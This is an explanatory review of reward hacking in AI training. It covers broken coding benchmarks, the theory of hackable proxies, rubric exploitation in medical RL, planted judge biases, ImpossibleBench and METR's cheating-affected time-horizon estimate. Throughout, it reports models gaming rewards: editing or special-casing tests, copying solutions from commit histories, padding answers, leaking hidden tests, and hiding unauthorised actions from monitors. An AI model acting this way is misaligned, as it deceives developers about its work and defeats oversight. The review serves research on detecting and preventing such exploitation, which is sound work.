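OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 (27 percent of the public set) as broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task,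 and classified 249 (34 percent) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the public set is broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same detail, so more may be broken.

The best models pass 80.3 percent of the public tasks. If only about 70 percent of those tasks are sound, at least a tenth of them must be broken ones that the models pass anyway, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which a more careful reading of the tests would not have revealed.

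### Testing, comparing and repairing a rule

The audits are also evidence in favour of readable rules. When a correct solution to the pylint problem fails, a reviewer can trace the failure to one line of the test and decide whether that line is reasonable. A neural network grading the same solution would return only a low score, with no line to inspect. Knox and colleagues did not have to train a driving system to discover that CARLA's reward favoured crashing. People can therefore find faults in readable rules if they have time, specific cases to work through and, ideally, examples of what trained systems do.

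It is unclear how much of this is due to readability. Siu and colleagues had no comparison group that judged an unreadable rule, and neither Knox and colleagues nor OpenAI measured how many faults reviewers would have found in an opaque one. Michaud and colleagues found the fault in their neural reward, but they needed saliency maps and handmade images. Kalra and Brown came closer to a comparison. Before training, their reward trees exposed a fault that was not visible in the neural model, but the researchers spotted it themselves.

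Readable rules are also easy to compare. A program can find a run on which two automata disagree, and anyone can see which of Booth and colleagues' four numbers has changed. But people who see a change may still not know whether it is an improvement, as with the 15 experts who abandoned a better reward. When the rule is a list of principles, even a change's effect on verdicts is uncertain until someone runs the executor on both versions.

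Repairing a faulty clause may require changes to training as well as to the rule. In CARLA's reward, the repair would mean changing a single weight, but Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a car that still drives badly might respond to a large collision penalty by refusing to move. They suggest starting with a better driver or raising the penalty gradually. SWE-bench Verified was also an attempt at repair, and at least 82 faulty problems remained in it. These studies show that people can locate a faulty clause, but they don't measure how often fixing it improves the trained system.

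Better presentation might make reviewers more reliable. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to each specification. They also suggest having people choose the valid specification from several instead of approving or rejecting one, which might counter the bias towards "valid". They want researchers to test such aids on people before claiming again that formal specifications are interpretable.

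## Why do trained systems exploit rules that people can read?

A reviewer tests a rule against the behaviour that comes to mind. Training tries out far more behaviour and keeps whatever raises the reward, so the rule also has to rank cases that nobody considered. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward could lead training astray. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

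J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's expected return. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true one.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because cleaning one more rewarded room means skipping at most the kitchen, which is worth the same to the owner.

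This changes if the robot can randomize which rooms it cleans. Suppose it always cleans only the kitchen, then switches to cleaning only the attic, and does so only half the time. The proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true return falls from 1 to 0.5. The proxy was safe only because the robot had eight plans to choose from.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions and no unreachable states. Rewards must depend only on the current step. A reward machine also qualifies if its state counts as part of the environment's state. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. Under these conditions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when either one of them gives every policy the same return or both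 rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case. Potential-based shaping is an example of the second.

The proof relies on visit counts. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

The return is a weighted sum of visit counts, so each reward function has one direction in which shifting the counts raises the return fastest. A policy that gives every action some probability can shift its counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. If the directions of fastest increase differ for the proxy and the true reward, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other.

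For example, a robot might clean each room half the time, with a proxy that ignores the kitchen. If it switches to cleaning the attic 60 percent of the time and the kitchen 30 percent, the proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1. Such shifts are impossible only if the two directions coincide, in which case both rewards rank all policies the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again by comparing these kinds of directions, and proves a similar result for errors in a simulator.

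Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction. This result is relevant to language models, which sample their answers and change gradually during training.

When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Gradually changing the true reward into its negative produces one. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so at the first tie the proxy gives equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies'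 visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they did, all the policies would tie at once and the proxy would be constant.

This result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer may not have written it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability only for a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the proxy. This is useful for comparing the end of training with the start, but the proof doesn't cover the policies in between.

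A proxy can also be hackable without being exploited in practice, because the definition counts reversals that are tiny or that training would never encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its proxy return would be low and its true return high, which makes the proxy hackable but is hardly a practical concern. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a training update induces hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The theorem is therefore little help in estimating how often exploitation happens, but it does rule out a general guarantee of safety for an imperfect proxy, whether the proxy is a formula or a neural network.

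### Four sources of error

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much medicine to give a feverish child, and a rubric determines the reward for its answer. The rubric could fail in four ways.

A readable rule may omit something that matters. If no criterion forbids unnecessary tests, an answer can recommend a risky one without losing points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how a rubric reward changed. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, a smaller change than the roughly one point caused by paraphrasing.

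The judge may also make mistakes. If a criterion requires a reliable source and the judge can't look sources up, an invented reference may earn the point.

Even with complete criteria and a perfect judge, the weights may let several minor merits outweigh a serious error.

Finally, a learned rule may come from examples unlike the answers that the policy later produces. If, for instance, every example that lists side effects also gives the right dose, a rule that requires the list would separate good answers from bad ones without checking the dose.

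These causes are separate, so removing one leaves the others in place. A perfect judge would catch the invented reference but would still ignore the risky test. Adding a criterion about tests wouldn't correct the weights.

### A wrong dose with good manners

Suppose the rubric gives the correct dose a weight of 3 and eight easy criteria, such as a reminder to offer fluids and a friendly closing line, a weight of 1 each, for a total of 11. An answer with the correct dose that meets four easy criteria scores 7/11, or 0.64. An answer with the wrong dose that meets all eight scores 8/11, or 0.73. If GRPO compares just these two answers, the correct one falls below their average of 7.5/11, so training makes it less likely and the wrong one more likely.

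The rubric gives its highest score, 11/11, to an answer that gets the dose right and meets every other criterion, but the policy may rarely write one. If it gets the dose right 30 percent of the time and meets each easy criterion half the time, independently, it will write a perfect answer about once in 850 attempts. Its expected reward is (0.9 + 4)/11, or about 0.45. Learning to meet every easy criterion would add 4/11, while learning to get every dose right would add only 2.1/11 and would probably be much harder.

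Suppose the policy must choose between working carefully on the dose and padding the answer. Careful work gets the dose right with probability q and meets four easy criteria, so its expected reward is (3q + 4)/11. Padding earns 8/11, which is more even when q is 1. If the weight on the dose is raised from 3 to w, careful work earns more only when wq is greater than 4. The weight must then be above 8 for a policy that gets the dose right half the time, and above 40 for one that gets it right a tenth of the time. The weight needed to favor careful work therefore depends on how often the policy gets the dose right, which the rubric's author may not know.

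This calculation assumes that padding and care compete. If they don't, the policy can learn the easy criteria first, and then it can gain more reward only by getting the dose right. Training should favour correct doses, provided that the policy sometimes produces them. Padding does lasting damage when it interferes with the important part of the answer, or when correct answers are too rare for training to reinforce. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a similar argument about easy criteria and presents it as a claim about the objective, not a proof of where training will end up.

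The paper's editing test shows that the incentive exists in a real medical reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning an extra item. In the training experiments, the rubric score rose, but the score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell by about half. Answers became four times as long. The trained policy's reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

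*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models in text-based games and found that, for most models and games, exploitation became more frequent as the task got harder. This is some evidence for the argument about correct answers that are hard to produce, but it shows how existing models behave, not how a rubric changes a model during training.

### How training makes rare errors common

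A judge that is almost always right can still be a poor training reward. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give full marks regardless of quality. Someone who checks 100 answers before training has a 90 percent chance of seeing no such answer. If each round of training then doubles the odds of the phrase appearing, about half of all answers will contain it after ten rounds, and 97 percent after fifteen. The judge's error rate has risen from almost zero to nearly 100 percent because the answers have changed, even though the judge has not.

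*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses this as the average size of the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward over the states and actions that the policy visits. The gap for each state and action can stay fixed while the average grows, because training leads the policy towards those where the proxy reward is too high.

The medical experiments show a similar pattern. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the one used for the reward accepted answers that a different model rejected. After training, this happened on nearly half. Agreement measured before training was therefore a poor guide to agreement afterwards, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

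The change can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and true returns rose together at first, then the true return collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In another case, a simulated running robot learned a cartwheel that scored so much higher than its earlier behaviour that it broke the simulator. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a rule will remain safe under more training or a better algorithm.

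### Perfect on the examples

The rule about side effects shows why perfect accuracy on examples isn't enough. An answer can have the right or wrong dose, and it can include or omit the list of side effects, which makes four combinations. Suppose the examples contain only two of these. In 60 percent, the answer has the right dose and the list, and in the other 40 percent it has neither. A rule that requires the list classifies every example correctly.

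A policy trained on this rule will learn to include the list every time. Once it does, the accuracy of its doses can fall without lowering the reward. If the share of correct doses falls to 50 percent, the proxy return will have risen from 0.6 to 1 while the true return will have fallen from 0.6 to 0.5. Half the answers will then combine a wrong dose with a list of side effects, a combination that never appeared in the examples. As with the brake light, testing the rule on more answers from the original source would not have revealed the problem.

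*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) formalises this situation. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true return than the reference policy. In the example with the list, the two are perfectly correlated under the original answers, but hacking still occurs because the correlation doesn't constrain behaviour that the reference policy never produces.

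Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a brittle estimate of what matters. Many rubrics fit the examples, but training uses only one, and the policy adapts to that rubric's peculiarities, including those that slightly different examples would have removed.

### Does readability invite exploitation?

Readable rules are arguably especially easy to exploit because anyone who reads them can see exactly what earns a reward. People do exploit ratings when they know the formula behind them. For example, Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to appear more selective and improve their ratings.

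Whether the same applies to an AI system depends on whether it has access to the rule's text. In ordinary rubric training, the rubric appears only in the judge's prompt, and only the resulting score affects the policy. A readable rubric therefore gives the policy the same kind of information as a neural reward model, and training can produce a policy that exploits either one without having read the rule.

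Access to the rule's text should matter most for exploits that are unlikely to occur by chance, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy has produced. Each run in the medical experiments generated 153,600 answers (64 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt, 300 steps). An exploit that initially appears once in a million answers has only about a one in seven chance of occurring in such a run. A capable model that can read the rule might work out the exploit on its first attempt. For example, a coding agent that can open the test file can write a program that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

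The medical experiments include one comparison of these situations. A method called RuscaRL uses the rubric to guide the policy's attempts during training, while standard rubric training does not. The score on the physicians' criteria fell by about the same amount with both methods. This suggests that the policy didn't need the rubric's text to learn to pad its answers, which is unsurprising because padding is easy to discover. The comparison gives little information about rare exploits, and the policy did not have the rubric during evaluation.

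Opaque reward models also have errors that policies can exploit, although their opacity may keep a policy from reading about those errors. The simulated hand that hovered in front of an object exploited a reward learned from human feedback, and Skalse and colleagues cite many cases in which agents exploited learned reward models in Atari games. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that a single overall score from a reward model or judge tends to favour length and style.

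Apart from any loss of secrecy, readable rules have the disadvantage of usually being short, so they may omit conditions that a neural network would pick up. Movva and colleagues' readable features predicted preferences less well than a neural reward model. A shorter rule isn't always more exploitable, since a network's extra conditions may be spurious. None of these studies compared a readable rule with an equally accurate opaque one. Still, a developer who shortens a rule to make it easier to read should check what was left out.

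The case for readability is stronger for repairs. The editing test that revealed the 7.3-point bonus needs only the final reward, so it would also work on a neural reward model. With a rubric, however, the developer can also look up which criteria changed from "no" to "yes" and rewrite them. With a neural model, the developer would usually have to collect examples of the exploit and retrain the network, without knowing exactly what else the retraining had changed. If the policy can read the rule, the developer could hide the text from it while keeping it available to reviewers. This would protect against exploits that depend on reading the rule, but not against those that training can find by trial and error.

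## How is exploitation of rules tested, and how much is found?

A policy's training reward can rise because its answers are improving or because it is exploiting the rule, and the reward alone doesn't show which. The basic test compares the judge that supplies the reward with reference judges, which are stronger and play no part in training. At regular intervals, the reference judges grade the same answers against the same rubric. If the training judge's average score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the reference judges' average rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, the gap must come from how the judges apply the criteria, because the answers, criteria and weights are identical.

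### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran this test on medical and scientific questions. In each domain, they trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). The reference panel was three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

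Before training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority verdict on 83 percent of criteria in medicine and 76 percent in science. The strong judge matched it on 92 percent in both. Errors in the policy's favour matter most, because training reinforces them. The weak judge gave credit that the panel withheld on 10 percent of the medical criteria and 20 percent of the scientific ones, compared with about 5 percent for the strong judge.

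To follow exploitation during training, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at what the policy has recently gained. Every 25 training steps, they compute

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

over all the criteria for 300 test prompts. Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The rate is then 3/8, or 37.5 percent. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited.

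Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both policies' rates started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest policy.

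The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes. Suppose all criteria have equal weights, and between two checkpoints the policy learns to meet 60 criteria while the judge wrongly credits another 40. The rate is then 40 percent. If the policy later learns only 20 new criteria and the judge again wrongly credits 40, the rate is 67 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of errors grew during training, but part of the increase in the rate may be due to slower learning.

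Learning also stalled by other measures. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing 19 percent of its gain (the paper's text says 25 percent). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Even with the weak judge, the policy ended better than it started by both measures, but the second half of training made it worse.

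### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types. A criterion for the question about the feverish child illustrates how the types differ: "Gives the dose and explains that it depends on the child's weight."

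- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36 percent of cases). The answer gives the dose without the explanation, and the judge accepts it.
- *Treating something implied as stated* (35 percent). The answer mentions the child's weight, and the judge assumes the explanation that the answer never gives.
- *Imprecise matching* (29 percent). The answer explains that the dose depends on age, and the judge accepts this related claim as if it were the required one.

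The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Stronger judges apparently make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The diagnoses are biased, however, because the researchers told GPT-5.4, itself a member of the panel, that the training judge had failed. It could only explain the failure, not report that the panel was wrong.

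### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

A panel of leading models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper diagnostic that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

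Δ = average of [ln P(answer | prompt) − ln P(answer | prompt, rubric)]

Both logarithms are averaged per token, which keeps long answers from dominating. If the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without being shown the rubric, the gap should shrink towards zero.

This works because the policy can already follow the rubric when it sees it. Before any training, the panel gave medical answers written with the rubric in view a score of 0.75. Without the rubric in view, training with the weak judge reached at most about half that score. The answers written with the rubric also stayed good throughout the runs with the weak judge, so they were a stable target.

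In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score gave no such signal, since it peaked at or near the end of every run. A developer could use the diagnostic to decide when to stop training, though it doesn't reveal which criteria the judge is getting wrong. It also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures progress towards whatever the rubric rewards.

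### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The strong judge's runs had this kind of fault. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the model trained on the strong judge, once using the rubric and once without it. According to the paper's text, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The paper's table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3 and 82.2 percent. On 312 of the 432 prompts in that table, the three models on the panel reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, switching from the trained model to the original on 304 of them.

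Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent in the second. The rise added about 13 points out of 100 to the score, and the fall subtracted about 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every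 criterion in the second group, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

Safety disclaimers increased the most, with answers meeting 60 percent of the criteria that asked for them, up from 26 percent. Answers also became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. Meeting more of the criteria for mentioning things was correlated with more false claims in total, but almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were false, so the added errors seem to come mainly from saying more. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with different weights to confirm this cause.

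The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because their prompt listed conciseness among the qualities to rate and included an instruction to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes a preference for the original model more likely. A comparison by doctors would be more convincing than one by the same three models under different instructions.

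On HealthBench, the two sets of preferences conflicted on 42 percent of prompts, compared with 72 percent (again excluding ties), and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The conflict may be smaller because HealthBench gives 22.5 percent of its weight to errors and unwanted content, though it also differs from the training rubrics in other ways. In all four training runs, judges without a rubric preferred the original model overall. The trained model did best in the science run with the strong judge, where it won 37.6 percent of comparisons.

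### When judges share a mistake

All these figures depend on the panel of judges. To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail", reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
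| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the panel may well be wrong when it unanimously rejects something that judge credits. Some of the 15 to 28 percent measured under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge's lower scores support the broader finding that it was easier to exploit. But this check used other rubrics and answers from older models, so it doesn't show how accurate any of the judges are on the answers that training produced.

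Mistakes that panel members share with the training judge hide exploitation. Suppose 30 of 100 newly credited criteria are really unmet. If even one panel member makes the same mistake as the training judge on 20 of them, the measured rate is 10 percent instead of 30. If a panel member shares every mistake, the measured rate is zero, however much the policy exploits them. Using models from different developers makes this less likely, but those models may have learned from similar text and may all favour confident answers, for example. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out shared failures. They also trained each combination of domain and judge only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

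### Planting a known bias

If researchers plant the error themselves, they know what there is to exploit and can date when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a test environment called CHERRL. Its training reward is

r = clean score + 0.5b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge with a rubric, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a rigid format, warm closing phrases and praise of the answer itself.

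The average difference between the training reward and the clean score is half the share of answers with the feature, so a difference of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers have it. The researchers count exploitation as starting at the first step where this difference and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both pass their thresholds. They try 12 combinations of thresholds and use the most common result.

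They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit warm closings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because each was rare in that dataset.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
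| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers. Exploitation generally began later when the ratio was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that training initially discourages such features along with the bad answers that contain them.

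This is plausible for self-praise, but there were only six runs, and the ratio depends on the period. Over the first 30 steps, it was 1.01 for the format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for words on HealthBench, but exploitation of the format began more than 200 steps later. The size of the bonus also matters. For words on HealthBench, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

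Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the format, which was hard for the small policy to produce. When explicitly prompted for each feature, the untrained model produced the format only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for each of the other three.

Self-praise was harmful even though it appeared late in training. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer who had stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed the problem. On VerInstruct, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the answers, the same policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without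 the bias. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards the same features as the planted bias, which would be an example of judges sharing a mistake.

CHERRL can also be used to test methods for detecting exploitation. The researchers built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with later ones and narrows down when a suspicious pattern began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward, but not the clean score or the planted feature. Over the six runs, its estimates differed from the reference starting point by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read a few answers at a time, without comparing steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Exploitation occurred in all six runs, so the reported results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm during training without exploitation.

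The planted features are also easier to recognise than a subtle factual error, and each run contained only one. The clean score is imperfect too. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy could also exploit a bias in the clean judge that nobody planted, and comparing the two scores would not reveal it.

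### Tests that contradict the task

When the rule is a program, it is clear whether a solution passed, but not necessarily whether it used an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by making an honest pass impossible. It changes the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the written task, and instructs the model to follow the task. If a function should return 4, a *one-off* change makes the test expect 5, while a *conflicting* change keeps the test that expects 4 and adds one that expects 5. A model's cheating rate is the share of these problems it passes, ideally zero.

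The benchmark contains 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, made comparisons succeed regardless of the values, or wrote code that behaved differently on repeated calls. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

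Small changes to the set-up produced very different cheating rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. A similar change on the conflicting SWE-bench problems reduced its rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Giving it a way to flag the problem for a person and quit reduced the rate further, to 9 percent, although this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Cheating rates can therefore be compared between models only if the models have the same instructions and options.

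Because every pass is a known violation, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how many violations a judge misses. Two Claude models reviewed the records of passing attempts and caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one case that a judge missed, the tested model had justified its change as necessary for compatibility with older code. Missed violations are a problem for any study that uses a language model to count exploits.

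ImpossibleBench doesn't measure how often models cheat on ordinary problems, where an honest solution is available. It tests finished models, so it also can't show whether training on a particular rule caused the behaviour. Some passes may come from models mistaking a faulty test for a clarification of the task. ImpossibleBench found more cheating on problems whose original versions were easier, whereas *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more exploitation in harder games. The two findings may not conflict, because making a problem impossible changes what its difficulty means. The tested models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

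### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating. Some attempts, for example, revealed information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

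The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust, partly because it has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model passed four of those five tasks, three of them by cheating, its success rate would be 20 percent with cheating counted as failure and 80 percent with cheating counted as success. Leaving out the three attempts would give 50 percent, based on only two tasks.

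Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. But cheating that METR didn't detect counts as success, which makes the estimate too high. Detection is difficult even when testers can read a model's reasoning. The Decoder reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute studied cheating on cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of unauthorised actions in 40 percent of cases.

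METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

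## Which changes to the rules reduce exploitation?

Developers often discover a gap in a rubric only after a policy has learned to exploit it, and must then repair the rubric and train again. To find gaps earlier, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack each rubric before training begins.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the prompt alone. It then repeats these steps:

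1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task, and describes the defect.
2. A judge grades the answer against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

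The loop ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks until the repair added the missing check.

On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the preferred answer 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew (on one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66), so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

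The attacker has to write actual answers. When it only described possible defects, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent, and the repaired rubrics did worse than the originals on one set of chat questions. When it wrote answers without deliberate defects, accuracy was 72.8 percent.

In the same comparison, the rubric writers from OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM scored 68.0 and 68.5 percent, below the unrepaired rubrics. This doesn't contradict their earlier results, because both are small models and were used here with a judge they had not been trained with.

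Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small chatbots on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of chatbot and measure, by varying margins. The smallest chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the best competitor. The strongest chatbot's rate rose from 40.0 to 42.4 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for the best competitor.

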